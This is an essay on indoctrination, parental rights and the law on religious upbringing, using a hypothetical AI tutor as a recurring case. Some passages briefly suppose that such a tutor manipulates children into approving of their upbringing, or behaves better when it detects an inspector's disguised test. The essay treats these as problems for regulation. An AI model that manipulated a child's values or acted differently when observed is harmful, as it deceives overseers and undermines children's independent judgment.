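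John White therefore looked at the teacher's intentions. On his account, an indoctrinator intends the pupil to believe something so firmly that nothing will shake the belief. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena replied with the example of a maths teacher who proves that 2 is the only even prime number, which her pupils then rightly believe unshakably. Snook's version avoids this counterexample because it requires the teacher to intend that pupils believe regardless of the evidence. But sincere believers rarely intend that. They think the evidence supports them and may even invite questions, while passing on the closed-mindedness they learned from someone else. An AI tutor makes this problem with intention-based definitions worse, since it could close a child's mind without anyone, including its makers, intending it.

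Wareham defines indoctrination by its result, as teaching that makes a pupil closed-minded by cutting her beliefs off from the reasons for and against them. This definition covers accidental cases, and it doesn't require the damage to be permanent, so a woman who leaves a cult at eighteen was still indoctrinated in it.

But not all closed-mindedness seems bad. Ranalli mentions pupils who learn that the Earth is round and would dismiss a flat-earther without listening. A harder problem is that the test seems to need a mind that is capable of being open. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Sonia Maria Pavel asks what it would mean for second graders to be suitably open-minded about the flag on their classroom wall, or about a sign that reads "Everyone is welcome here". (A school in Idaho reprimanded a teacher for that sign.) The school is still trying to develop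 reasoned open-mindedness in them. Pavel also suspects that people apply the test unevenly, worrying less about a closed-minded attachment to personal liberty than about one to a creed.

Pavel is right that it isn't useful to ask whether Nora, at four, weighs evidence properly. But we can ask whether she does it better at eight than she did at six, and whether she does it worse on some subject. We can also apply this test to liberals.

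Lopez makes the more radical claim that teaching critical thinking is also indoctrination, because indoctrination works mainly on values and shapes how a person will treat evidence before she meets it. Even if one accepts this use of the word, it matters which lesson a child learns. A girl taught that asking for reasons is wicked can't examine that lesson without breaking it, while one taught to ask for reasons can also ask why she should value reasoning, and some people do decide that they value it too much.

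Ranalli builds a definition on this difference in a longer paper, *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination*. Under this definition, indoctrination instils closed-minded belief through self-protecting content, which includes the message that seriously considering the alternatives is shameful or stupid. This is useful for anyone writing a rule because an outsider can find the message in the lesson itself.

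### Taking a parent's word for it

Philosophers have argued about this most in the case of religious upbringing. Michael Hand, a British philosopher of education, objected that faith schools teach pupils to believe religious claims, none of which anyone knows to be true. He argued that teachers who succeed in this have indoctrinated their pupils, since the evidence alone wouldn't have convinced them.

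In *Religious Upbringing Reconsidered* (2002), Hand argued that this need not condemn every parent who says grace. Young children regard their parents as authorities on practically everything, and it is rational to believe someone you take to be an authority. Nora believes that the stove is hot and that whales aren't fish because her father told her so. If she believes in God on the same basis, she has a reason for her belief. She may lose that reason at ten or twelve, if she notices that her father is no expert on God and that her friend's equally sensible father says something different.

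Critics can object that the father is taking advantage of a mistake. Nora trusts him about God because she thinks he knows, but he is aware that equally thoughtful people disagree. Ranalli similarly argues that teaching that God definitely exists, or definitely doesn't, gives the false impression that no reasonable person thinks otherwise. A father who said "I believe this, and Grandpa doesn't" would avoid the objection and still pass on his faith.

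Whether the belief stays open to revision also depends on what else comes to support it. By the time Nora learns that her father is fallible, she may believe because of her friends, the songs at her grandmother's funeral or a fear of hell, so losing her original reason may not change her belief.

Michael Merry, in *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs* (2005), is more optimistic about firm religious teaching. When a small child asks what happens when you die, a parent might say that God judges us or that we are born again. Merry thinks the parent is indoctrinating only if they hope to make the belief unshakable, and that they owe the child some account of what other people believe. Many people from strict homes grow up able to reflect on their faith and revise it. But Merry admits that some never get over the fear they learned as children, and a parent can't tell in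 advance whether their child will be one of them.

John Tillson is much stricter. Wareham (2024) explains and criticises his position in *Non-cognitive religious influence and initiation*. Tillson thinks adults should encourage a belief or attitude if it would be irrational to lack it, discourage it if it would be irrational to have it, and otherwise discuss it without pushing either way. He thinks religious beliefs matter a great deal but reason doesn't compel anyone to accept or reject them, so parents as well as teachers should leave children to make up their own minds.

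The rule is clear, but it covers much more than religion. Nobody is rationally required to love their country, live near their relatives or prefer an ambitious life to a quiet one, and these preferences also make a big difference to people's lives. Parents who followed Tillson's rule consistently would have to stop encouraging most of what they care about, which he could accept but few parents would.

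Wareham shares many of his conclusions but thinks he concentrates too much on belief. Suppose a woman has stopped believing in God after careful reading and thought, but feels sick with guilt whenever she misses church. She reasons well, but her upbringing still makes it hard for her to live by her conclusions. Wareham prefers Ben Colburn's idea of autonomy, on which people decide for themselves what makes a life valuable and then live accordingly. (Matthew Clayton's objection to enrolling children in a whole way of life doesn't depend on indoctrination either.) So if the right protects the ability to revise one's views, it should also protect the ability to live by the revised views.

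Hand's defence of parents works less well for an AI tutor. Nora would have excellent grounds for trusting a tutor that had been right thousands of times about fractions, volcanoes and spelling. If it then told her which religion was true, she would trust it on that question too, even though it had no such record there. Her father will sooner or later make a mistake she can notice, perhaps about a dinosaur, which gives her a reason to question his other claims. She would have much less reason to question a tutor that is almost never wrong about anything she can check.

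### Asking her when she is thirty

Parents who make a child practise the piano often say that she will thank them one day. One could turn this into a standard and judge an upbringing by whether the grown child approves of it. This standard has several advantages. Parents wouldn't have to be neutral, officials wouldn't have to decide which options matter, and the person who has to live with the results would judge them. It would allow piano practice and vaccinations, and rule out a good deal of cruelty.

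The right would also have given Paul Hirst a say in his upbringing. Hirst, a well-known philosopher of education, grew up in the Glanton Brethren, a strict Christian sect that taught that affection and emotion had no place in daily life. Tillson's *The Aims of Upbringing, Reasonable Affect, and Parental Rights* discusses Hirst's memoir of that childhood. Hirst concluded that his parents had wronged him by indoctrinating him and stifling his feelings, but to Tillson's surprise, he also thought they had a right to bring him up in their religion.

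Suppose 95 of 100 children brought up in one way approve of their upbringing at thirty, compared with 60 of 100 brought up in another way. These figures alone don't show which group had better childhoods. The parents in the first group may have been kinder and listened to their children more. Or they may have taught them that gratitude is the highest virtue and that only weak people complain about their childhood, while the parents in the second group taught their children to question everything, and 40 of them went on to question how they were brought up.

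A person's approval of her upbringing is evidence that it was good only to the extent that people with bad upbringings are less likely to approve of theirs. Suppose that, among ordinary families, 90 in 100 people with good upbringings approve of them, compared with 45 in 100 people with bad ones. Learning that someone approves then doubles the odds that her upbringing was good. Now suppose a superhuman educator can get 99 in 100 people to approve of whatever it has done to them. Its approval rate would be higher than that of even the good ordinary families, but approval would be equally likely whether the upbringing was good or bad, so learning that someone approves wouldn't change the odds.

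Such an educator could lead Nora to approve of her childhood without ordering her to be grateful. Approval depends on what a person values, what she remembers and what she compares her childhood with, and a tutor that talked to Nora every day could influence all three. It could teach her to value the qualities it had given her, remind her often of her happiest afternoons, and tell her true stories about children in much worse homes. If she began to sound resentful at thirteen, it would have years to change how she felt.

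Human parents also do some of this, but less reliably. Lopez worries that indoctrination instills the values that later justify it, because the grown child, like Rousseau's Emile, judges it by those values.

Researchers could test what the 95 in 100 approval rate means by using the same method to teach the opposite values. If 95 in 100 approved of their upbringing whether they had learned to obey authority or to resist it, the rate would reflect the power of the method and be little evidence that the values are good. Nobody should run that experiment on purpose. But if families of many faiths used the same AI tutor, each with its own instructions, researchers could compare the children once they had grown up, adjusting as well as they could for other differences between the families.

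Colburn's account suggests a repair. He requires that a person would endorse her values on reflection, and also that her reflection be independent, meaning free of influences such as manipulation that worked without her knowledge. That condition is sensible, but it needs an account of manipulation, which the appeal to later approval was meant to make unnecessary.

Disapproval is probably better evidence than approval. If an educator had every means of winning Nora's thanks and she still says the educator wronged her, people should take that seriously. It isn't proof, because new friends or another AI could have taught her to resent a decent childhood. Disapproval can also come late. Hirst was about thirty-five, and eighteen years away from home, before he felt much less inhibited, so a survey at thirty might have recorded him as content.

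### What an inspector could check

Suppose Nora's parents belong to a strict church and give her an AI tutor that will teach her until she is eighteen. Under a rule that protected her options, the tutor couldn't skip biology to please the church, or let her reach sixteen unable to earn a living outside the community. Inspectors could check this fairly easily by testing her reading and maths at twelve, while there was still time to catch up, and asking whether she knew how to apply for a job or a college. But she might pass every test and still want only the life the tutor had taught her to want.

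A rule that protected Nora's ability to change her mind would reach further. The tutor couldn't tell her that doubt is a sin, hide from her that thoughtful people disagree with her church, or turn cold when she asked an awkward question. Lesson records would show whether the tutor had called doubt a sin, but coldness would be harder to find because each reply might seem fine on its own. Inspectors could also show Nora some surprising facts, including a few on subjects her church cares about, and see whether she took those in as well as the rest. They would have to interpret the results carefully, because children often agree with adults to be polite, and a child who holds on to a belief may have a good reason.

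The tutor is easier to examine than a parent. Inspectors can't rerun Nora's upbringing to test her father, but they could have a thousand conversations with the tutor while posing as a ten-year-old who has begun to doubt. They would need to disguise these tests well, because a tutor that recognised one might behave better than usual. Even then, they could miss a tutor that leaves a child's mind open because it can predict what the child will conclude.

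A rule based on later approval would forbid whatever the adult Nora would object to, and nobody could check that for about twenty-five years. By then the tutor might have brought up a whole generation. The standard does support one prohibition that inspectors could enforce from the start, which is a ban on companies training a tutor to make children approve of how it teaches them. Inspectors would need to see what the company had rewarded the tutor for during training.

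## Who may decide what a child is brought up to believe?

An inspector who examines Nora's tutor needs a rule to apply, and somebody must have the authority to write it. Her parents picked the tutor and belong to the church. Her neighbours have some interest in how she turns out, because they will share a country with her. Nora will live with the result longest, but at four she is too young to have a view.

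Philosophers who write about this question mostly argue over comprehensive views, which are religious, moral or philosophical outlooks on how to live that reasonable people disagree about. Almost all of them think parents should teach a child not to steal, but they disagree about whether parents may also teach her that Jesus rose from the dead or that eating animals is wrong.

### Parents as a small government

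Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, gives the strictest answer by extending to parents a principle many liberals already apply to governments. People don't choose their first country, and its government can force them to do things, so it should act only on principles they can accept whatever their religion. It would be wrong for a government to promote Methodism, even if Methodists led better lives, because that would make Catholics and atheists serve an end they reject. Children don't choose their families either, and parents also force them to do things and greatly affect how their lives go. Clayton concludes that parents, like governments, shouldn't enrol anyone in a comprehensive view. Enrolment includes baptising a child, getting her to pray and encouraging her to believe, if the aim is that she should end up holding and practising the faith. Atheists who teach a small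 child to reject religion are also enrolling her.

A government that sends an adult Catholic to Methodist services overrides her convictions, but parents who take a four-year-old to services don't, because she has none yet. Clayton replies that she will have them later. People in a free society predictably come to disagree about religion, and parents can't tell what their child will come to believe, so she may well look back and reject what they made her take part in. He argues that since there are decent ways to bring her up without it, they have a strong reason to choose one of those, even if they also make sure that she can leave the religion. *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* (Hohl 2025) recounts Clayton's comparison with a surgeon, who should wait until a comatose patient can be asked before giving them a nose job.

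For Clayton, the parents' motive matters a great deal. Two families can serve the same meat, one for a balanced diet and the other to raise a committed meat-eater, and only the second does wrong. Parents may even use a religious school if they chose it because it is nearby. Clayton also wants parents to teach justice and morality firmly, since children must respect other people's rights even if they might grow up to disagree with those rights. His latest book applies the argument to schools, according to the publisher's description in Progressive Geographies' *Matthew Clayton, Independence for Children* (2025). He argues there that parents should introduce children to competing views of how to live, and that governments should phase out religious schools.

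In *What Parents May Teach their Children*, Andrew Franklin-Hall (2019) doubts that anyone can bring up a child neutrally. He points out that people usually care about things before they have opinions about them, and that children start caring early. He mentions preschoolers who were already interested in the relative size of their Manhattan apartments. Nobody had formally taught them to care about this, but adults remark on the size of apartments when they visit one another. Parents who keep quiet about what matters in life can often foresee which values their child will pick up instead.

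A government can answer that adult citizens are responsible for their own values. A small child isn't, so her parents bear some responsibility for whatever they could have foreseen. She might later object to a hands-off upbringing ("You knew I'd learn to care about apartments, and you let me") just as reasonably as to a religious one. If she could reasonably reject either, Clayton's test doesn't single out the religious one. Franklin-Hall adds that even the agreed part of morality needs a justification. Sooner or later a child asks why she has to be fair when she doesn't want to. Her parents can say that God commands it, that every person has dignity, or that it simply is so, but each of these answers belongs to some comprehensive view.

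This is a serious problem for the claim that a neutral upbringing is available. Clayton can still say it is worse for someone else to choose your values on purpose than for you to drift into them. But some people would rather have got their values from loving parents than from chance, so reasonable people disagree about that too.

If Nora's parents tell the tutor to bring her up in their church, they are enrolling her, even though a machine does the teaching. An AI tutor could also make the neutral ideal easier to follow. Many parents would struggle to hide what they think about heaven when a pet dies, whereas a tutor could calmly explain what several religions teach. But an AI tutor also makes Franklin-Hall's objection harder to escape. Parents can only guess how their silence will affect their child. A company with ten million pupils could count how many of those who always got the even-handed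 answer had stopped praying by the age of twelve. Once it knew, it could hardly disclaim responsibility by saying it hadn't intended the result.

### What a close relationship allows

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift begin by asking why children should have parents at all, since state institutions could feed and clothe them. In *Parents’ Rights, Children’s Religion* (2020), Swift answers that children need to love and identify with particular adults who also have authority over them, because that is how they learn self-control and, eventually, how to run their own lives. This relationship requires the adults to be themselves, which they couldn't be if they chose every supper and bedtime story from an official manual. As parents, they therefore have only the rights that the relationship requires.

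This allows a good deal of religion at home. A father who hid his faith from his daughter would keep back a large part of himself, so he may say grace in front of her and take her to church to show her what he cares about. He may hope that she comes to believe, but he may not do any of this in order to make her believe. Swift also thinks that introducing her to his faith doesn't require weekly services for years.

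Brighouse and Swift had earlier been more permissive. Their 2014 book, *Family Values*, also let parents deliberately shape some of a child's values where a close relationship needed it. In *Family Values Reconsidered* (2017), they admitted that they had been unclear, and distinguished between sharing one's values spontaneously, sharing them deliberately, and deliberately trying to influence the child's. They imagined a grown child who tells her parents that she understands why they raised her on the Bible, because their beliefs left them no other way to be close to her. Brighouse and Swift found it hard not to think that something was wrong with the parents' beliefs. Swift's later paper rules out deliberate direction in religion altogether.

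The hardest case for the theory is a mother who is convinced that her daughter will go to hell unless she believes. She can't love the girl without steering her, because to her loving and steering are the same thing. Swift concedes that every option she has is morally bad in some way. He thinks she wrongs her daughter but that the daughter might reasonably forgive her. The most devout parents therefore can't meet the theory's standard while also giving their children the love that, on this theory, children need. Governments can't do much about such steering, because watching families closely enough to catch it would ruin the spontaneity that makes families valuable.

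The theory is clearer than its rivals on delegation. Swift says that parents plan their choice of school in a way they don't plan their talk at supper, and that the parent-child relationship doesn't need teachers who guide a child towards her parents' religion. He concludes that a government could ban schools that do this, even those whose pupils learn to think for themselves, without violating parents' rights. Programming a tutor is much more like choosing a school than like saying grace. When Nora's father prays at the table she gets to know him a little better, but she wouldn't if the tutor prayed on his instructions. The tutor could explain to her what his church teaches without urging her to accept it, since Swift allows a limited period of Sunday school on those terms.

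He also imagines robots that could raise children as well as parents do, or slightly better. He thinks people could reasonably refuse to hand the job over, because raising a child contributes so much to many adults' lives. That is a reason to let parents keep their role, but it doesn't entitle them to a robot's help in steering the child.

### Convincing without controlling

Many parents will find it strange that they may tell a child about their religion but may not try to persuade her that it is true. Hohl thinks such persuasion is permissible. She thinks the coma comparison is misleading because children are awake. They ask why from the age of two or three, and parents usually have to give them some kind of answer. Hohl objects to trying to control a child's values, but not to trying to influence them.

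She uses five tests to tell them apart. Parents respect a child's independence only if they encourage questions, tell the truth about the views they discuss, don't punish the child for disagreeing, don't make her show allegiance outwardly, and respect values that differ from theirs. These tests are strict enough to rule out conditioning a child into a faith before she can discuss it, religious schooling that aims at belief, and any creed that requires parents to raise their children in an authoritarian way.

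A further condition is that parents let the child spend a lot of time with adults they don't control, such as godparents or neighbours, and encourage those adults to speak frankly. At least some of these adults must not share the parents' views. Atheists, for example, would have to let a Christian friend make the case for Christianity to their daughter, and could then explain why they disagree.

A critic could reply that a child who depends on her parents for everything will probably adopt their values however gently they offer them. Hohl answers that influence differs from control in what the parents intend. But she also takes the imbalance of power seriously, so she wants other adults involved. She says that parents who leave those adults out knowingly put their child in a position where the child is unlikely to resist. So likely effects also seem to matter, at least when the parents know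 about them.

An AI tutor could meet all five of Hohl's conditions more reliably than most parents, since it needn't lose its temper or tire of questions. But if it still brought 99 in 100 children to their parents' faith, a father who chose the tutor for that reason could hardly claim he was only trying to convince his daughter. Hohl's conditions leave children reasonably free partly because ordinary persuasion so often fails.

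The tutor also wouldn't count as an outside influence as long as the parents controlled its settings. An AI they didn't control might count. But if Nora's godmother, her neighbour and her teacher all got their answers from the same model, she would have fewer independent influences than she seemed to.

### Parents' convictions and other people's votes

William Galston, an American political theorist, gives parents more say. *Parents, Government, and Children* balances three sets of interests: the child's interest in developing, the state's civic interest, and the parents' interest in "expressive liberty", which is the freedom to live by one's deepest sense of what gives life meaning. For many people, raising children is a large part of living that way. Robinson (2017) points out in *Liberal-Democratic States Should Privilege Parental Efforts to Instill Identities and Values* that Galston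 doesn't think the parents' interest can be reduced to their duty to serve the child's. Galston sets limits on parents, who may not raise a child to be servile, but he worries more about governments, because illiberal ones typically try to come between parents and children and replace many family traditions with one official culture.

It isn't always clear how far this goes. *Liberal Pluralism*, The American Prospect's review of Galston's book of the same name, objects that he strongly favours parents in disputes over schooling but takes no position on vouchers for private schools. *Moral Education in the Liberal State* argues differently and reaches a more definite conclusion, that reasonable citizens should be allowed to choose the worldview in which state-sponsored schools educate their children, so that no single approach has a monopoly.

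Galston's critics ask how one person's self-expression can justify authority over someone else. Swift observes that nobody thinks he may raise your child in his religion, and asks why he may raise his own child in it. Robinson tries to avoid this problem by basing the parents' claim on the child's interests. He cites a survey of 12,386 young Americans in which those with a settled ethnic identity reported more self-esteem and a stronger sense of purpose. The evidence is only correlational, and he uses ethnic identity as a stand-in for the parents' identity and values, so we can't learn much from it about teaching a child a creed. He also reports that young immigrants did well when they identified with both their parents' culture and the national one, which gives little support for keeping outsiders away.

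Robinson defends parents' *efforts* to pass on their values, not the outcome, since children influence their parents too and the world outside the home competes with both. An AI tutor could make that distinction much more important. Galston would presumably let parents hire one, as they can hire a human teacher. But if the tutor nearly always succeeded in passing on the parents' values, hiring it would let them decide what their children believe, and that needs a separate argument.

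Amy Gutmann argues in *Democratic Education* (1987) that neither parents, governments nor experts should decide alone how children are educated. Because adults disagree about this, she wants them to settle much of it through democratic politics, with parents and professional teachers each keeping part of the authority. She sets two limits on what a majority may do. Nobody may use education to stifle rational deliberation about different ways of living (nonrepression), and no educable child may be left out (nondiscrimination). Parents can still pass on their faith at home, but they cannot veto lessons that prepare children to deliberate as citizens.

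This is hard on families who always lose the vote. The rule against repression should protect them from the worst decisions, but the majority and its officials will usually decide what counts as repression. A church that regards doubt as a temptation won't think the rule is neutral, because it requires the deliberation that the church fears. Gutmann could accept this, since she defends democracy without claiming that it suits every way of life equally well.

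Under her rule, Nora's tutor couldn't shut down questions about God or the government, even on the orders of Nora's parents or a school board. Her argument also suggests that the public should have some say in how tutors answer children. That may be hard to arrange because a tutor produces different lessons for every child. Voters can read a textbook before a school board adopts it, but they might approve a tutor without knowing what it would say.

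### What American courts let parents refuse

Most of these philosophers describe how parents ought to behave. Hohl leaves open what the law should enforce, and notes that officials often couldn't check parents' motives without intruding badly. Courts have mainly had to decide the narrower question of when a parent can say no to a school.

In 1922 Oregon's voters passed a law that would have made most children between eight and sixteen attend public schools. A private military academy and an order of Catholic nuns that ran private schools sued. The US Supreme Court sided with them unanimously in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), and wrote that a child is "not the mere creature of the State". The ruling let parents choose private schools, but the Court said that states could still inspect every school and require the studies that good citizenship plainly needs.

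*Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the Amish case that worried Feinberg, let parents keep their children out of school after eighth grade. Wisconsin had fined three fathers five dollars each for doing so. Chief Justice Burger wrote that only a state interest "of the highest order" could override their religious practice, and that one or two more years of school would add little to the practical training Amish teenagers already got at home. He relied heavily on the fact that the Amish had lived this way for three centuries. He said a parent with a merely philosophical objection to modern life would have no such claim.

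In Wisconsin v. Yoder, Justice William O. Douglas wanted to know what the children thought. Frieda Yoder had testified that her own religion kept her from attending high school, so Douglas agreed with the majority in her father's case. Nobody had asked the other two children, Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy, and he dissented in their fathers' cases. He wrote that a boy of fourteen might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and would have to break with the Amish to do it. The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and that nothing in the record showed that they disagreed. That was true, but a teenager who did disagree would have had few ways to tell the Court.

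For decades after *Yoder*, judges were reluctant to apply it to ordinary lessons. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled against Tennessee parents who had religious objections to a series of reading textbooks. It reasoned that a pupil who reads about an idea doesn't have to affirm it.

The Supreme Court took a different view in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* in June 2025. The school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its English lessons for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. In one of them, *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, a girl's favourite uncle marries a man. The board at first notified parents and let them withdraw their children, but stopped in 2023, saying the requests had become unmanageable. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued. By six votes to three, the Court ordered the board to notify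 them and let their children opt out while the case continued.

Under Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion, judges must decide whether the teaching poses what *Yoder* called "a very real threat of undermining" the religious beliefs that parents want to pass on. They have to consider the particular belief, the child's age, and whether the lesson is neutral or pressures pupils to conform. Alito thought these lessons did apply pressure, because the board had given teachers suggested replies to children who questioned the books, and the pupils were young enough to trust whatever a teacher told them. If a lesson fails the test, the school needs a compelling reason for refusing an opt-out and has to show that no less burdensome policy would work. This held even though the board's policy applied to every family alike. The board lost partly because it already let pupils miss sex education.

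Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, thought the majority had treated exposure to an idea as an injury. Some parents have religious objections to evolution, working mothers or interfaith marriage, and no school could warn them about every story that touched on one of these. She expected schools to drop such books to avoid the trouble, so children whose parents wanted the books would lose them too. The test gives judges some guidance, but "pressure to conform" can be hard to distinguish from a teacher's ordinary attempt to stop pupils insulting a classmate's family.

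*Mahmoud* may also apply to more than lessons. New York had fined Amish schools for admitting unvaccinated pupils, and an appeals court had ruled against the schools. In December 2025 the Supreme Court told that court to reconsider its ruling in light of *Mahmoud*.

A public school that used an AI tutor would probably have to satisfy the same test, and a five-year-old might well trust the tutor as much as a teacher. But the remedy works only if somebody knows beforehand what the lesson will contain. A board can send parents a list of five books, but not a list of everything a tutor will say to a child who asks why her friend has two dads.

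### What European courts require of schools

The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in teaching. Its wording covers more people than *Yoder* does, because it includes philosophical convictions, but the European Court of Human Rights has concentrated on how schools teach and has given parents much less power to withdraw a child. In 1976 it rejected a complaint from Danish parents about compulsory sex education. The Court held that a state may teach things that parents dislike if it does so in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and doesn't try to indoctrinate.

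Norway failed to meet that standard in *Folgerø v. Norway* (2007). In 1997 it had merged its lessons on Christianity and on other philosophies of life into one compulsory subject. Parents who belonged to the Norwegian Humanist Association wanted their children excused from all of it. They could get exemptions only from certain activities, such as prayers and hymns, and had to give reasons, which might mean revealing their private beliefs to the school. Christianity took up about half of the syllabus, and the law still said that schools should help give pupils a Christian upbringing. The Court ruled for the parents by nine votes to eight. The dissenters thought that Norway's history and its state church justified the emphasis on Christianity, so even judges who agree that teaching should be objective may disagree about how much time each religion should get.

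*Konrad v. Germany* (2006) concerned Christian parents whom German authorities had refused permission to teach their children at home instead of sending them to primary school. The European Court declared the family's complaint inadmissible, noting that European countries differ on home schooling and that Germany could reasonably want children from different backgrounds to meet. German judges had said that society had an interest in avoiding "parallel societies" and integrating minorities. The parents could still teach their religion after school and at weekends.

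*Konrad* is perhaps the most important of these cases for a family with an AI tutor. Even if a tutor could teach Nora fractions better than any school and present every religion fairly, it would not replace a classroom in Germany, because school is also where she would meet children whose parents believe other things. In many American states, her parents could keep her at home with the tutor. *Folgerø* could supply a standard for the tutor itself, though someone would have to decide what counts as objective when a child asks one question about one religion and then changes the subject.

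### The child's own rights

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, gives the child more of a voice than these cases do. Article 5 requires states to respect parents' right to guide a child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". Parents' authority is supposed to help her use her rights, and to shrink as she grows up. Article 12 lets a child who can form her own views express them in all matters affecting her, and adults must give those views weight according to her age and maturity. It also gives her a chance to be heard in court proceedings about her, so a judge applying it would have had good reason to ask Vernon Yutzy what he wanted.

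Article 14 requires states to respect the child's freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and also her parents' right to direct her in using it, according to her capacities. It doesn't specify an age at which she can refuse to go to church. An earlier draft explicitly allowed her to choose her own religion, but the drafters removed that provision after some governments objected. Several countries still entered reservations to the final article.

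Under Article 29, education should develop the child's personality and talents, prepare her for responsible life in a free society, and teach her respect for human rights, her parents, her own culture and values, and civilisations different from her own. A Catholic school or a secular one could sincerely claim to do all this. But a tutor that taught Nora to despise either her parents' church or everyone outside it would violate the article.

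A child's right to be heard helps her less if the tutor has already shaped what she will say. Her approval of her upbringing at thirty might prove little for the same reason. Giving her views due weight therefore has to include considering how she came to hold them.

### When nobody has changed the settings

In most of these legal systems, parents control religious life at home and have considerable choice among schools. American parents with religious objections can also withdraw a child from some lessons. The state decides how much education a child must get and what its own teachers may say about disputed questions, and in Germany it can require her to attend a school. The child controls very little at first. She gains a right to be heard well before she can decide for herself, and even at fifteen her wishes may count only if an adult asks about them.

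Suppose that Nora, at seven, asks her tutor, whose settings her parents have never changed, whether her dead grandfather is in heaven. The tutor might answer that people believe different things, suggest that she ask her father, or comfort her by saying yes. Clayton's argument supports the first answer. Swift's gives some support to the second, because talking about her grandfather can bring Nora and her father closer. Franklin-Hall could point out that a child who hears "people believe different things" for ten years also learns something from it, perhaps that such questions have no answers. A few employees at the company that made the tutor choose among these replies for millions of families, though they are neither the children's parents nor elected officials.

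*Pierce*, *Yoder*, *Mahmoud* and *Folgerø* limit what governments may do. Those limits would apply to a public school that assigned the tutor, but they don't bind a company that sells it to Nora's parents. Her parents can buy a different tutor, but that won't help much if all the popular ones give the same reply. The Convention's duties fall on states, which could pass laws about what companies' products tell children, but articles 5 and 14 don't specify what a seven-year-old should hear about heaven.

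Galston's argument suggests letting parents choose the answer, and Gutmann's suggests giving voters a say. A company could partly do both by letting parents adjust the tutor within limits set by legislators. It would still have to pick an answer for families who never open the settings, and there would probably be many.

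## How far do parents and schools shape what children come to believe?

A company's default answer about heaven matters a good deal if children keep what adults tell them, but much less if they drop it by fifteen. Religion and politics pass from parents to children much more reliably than tidiness does, though parents are often pessimistic about their influence. The Institute for Family Studies' *When it comes to religion and politics, parents are more influential* begins with a parent who hasn't managed to teach a ten-year-old to throw away her trash. It is less clear how much of the resemblance in religion and politics the parents caused.

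### Parents and children compared

In 2019 the Pew Research Center surveyed pairs of American parents and teenagers. About four in five Protestant parents, and a similar share of Catholic parents, had a teenager who identified with the same religious group. Fewer teenagers than parents said that religion was very important to them, though, so some of the teenagers were probably going along with their families. In another Pew survey, from 2023 and 2024, about a third of American adults had left the religion they grew up in. Many of those adults grew up decades before the teenagers did, so we can't use the two figures to predict how many of today's teenagers will leave.

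*Politics across Generations* (M. Kent Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers, 2009) draws on one of the longest records of political views in families. It uses interviews with Americans who were finishing high school in 1965, with their parents and, about thirty years later, with their own children. In both generations, children resembled their parents most in party loyalty and on issues that people feel strongly about, and less on vaguer matters such as trust in politicians. Parents who cared about politics and held steady views passed on more of them. Children who took on their parents' views early also tended to hold steadier views as adults.

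Talking to children about politics may influence their party loyalties less than one would expect. According to Penn State's *Children don't necessarily follow their parents' political footsteps*, children whose families discuss politics more are better at naming their parents' party but no more likely to join it. This is a little hard to reconcile with what Jennings and colleagues found. Perhaps political families pass on their loyalties mostly by other means, such as having friends who all vote the same way.

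Many parents don't try very hard to pass on their politics. Only 16% of American parents think it extremely or very important that their children share their party, according to the Institute for Family Studies. Studies of ordinary families therefore mostly measure the influence of parents who have only mild wishes about their children's politics, and are weaker evidence about determined parents.

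### What twins can show

A woman who votes like her father may have learned it from him. She may also have inherited a trait, such as a liking for order, that would have led her to the same party if another family had raised her. Researchers can't separate these two influences by studying most families, because the same parents supply both the genes and the home.

Twins offer a way round this. Identical twins have practically the same genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. Researchers measure an attitude in many pairs and split the variation in it into three parts:

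- *A*, the part that goes with genetic differences
- *C*, the part that goes with the shared environment, meaning whatever makes twins in the same family more alike, including their parents' teaching
- *E*, everything else, such as a friend only one twin has, plus errors in measuring the attitude

If the shared environment affects both kinds of twins equally, the correlation between identical twins should be *A* + *C*, and the correlation between fraternal twins should be *A*/2 + *C*. The difference is *A*/2, so doubling it gives *A*. Subtracting *A* from the identical twins' correlation gives *C*, and *E* is the rest of the total variance.

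If opinions on taxes correlate at 0.6 among identical twins and 0.4 among fraternal twins, then *A* is 0.4, *C* is 0.2 and *E* is 0.4. Genetic differences are associated with 40% of the variation in opinion, and differences between homes with 20%.

Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005), in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, compared the political attitudes of identical and fraternal twins in a large American sample. Critics replied that this method overstates the influence of genes. Identical twins may spend more time together and be treated more alike than fraternal twins, which could explain some of their extra similarity. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested explanations of this kind on new data and found little support for them.

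The method can also err in the other direction. People tend to marry someone with similar politics, so fraternal twins may get similar genes from both parents and end up more alike than the formula assumes. The formula then counts the extra likeness as an effect of the home. If 0.05 of the fraternal twins' correlation in the example came from this, the correct figures would be 0.5 for genes and 0.1 for the shared environment, which is half the shared-environment figure the formula gave.

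Even a perfect twin study would only describe differences within one population at one time. *Inheriting our politics, part 1* (Hecker, 2012) gives the example of height. Rich countries have largely eliminated malnutrition, so most of the remaining variation in height there is genetic, although food matters as much as ever to a child's growth. Similarly, children in a town where every family speaks Polish learn the language from other people, but upbringing can't explain differences in first language there because everyone has the same one.

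This makes twin studies a poor guide to what an AI tutor could do. If every child in the country got identical political lessons from the same tutor, and this wiped out the effect of differences between homes, genes in the tax example would account for 0.4 of the remaining 0.8, or half the variation instead of 40%. Heritability would rise even though a machine was teaching everyone. If each family instead set its tutor to teach the family's own politics, and the tutor did this very well, the share of variation due to the shared environment would grow and heritability would fall. A low figure for family influence today therefore does not limit how much a very unusual upbringing could shape what children believe.

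### After they leave home

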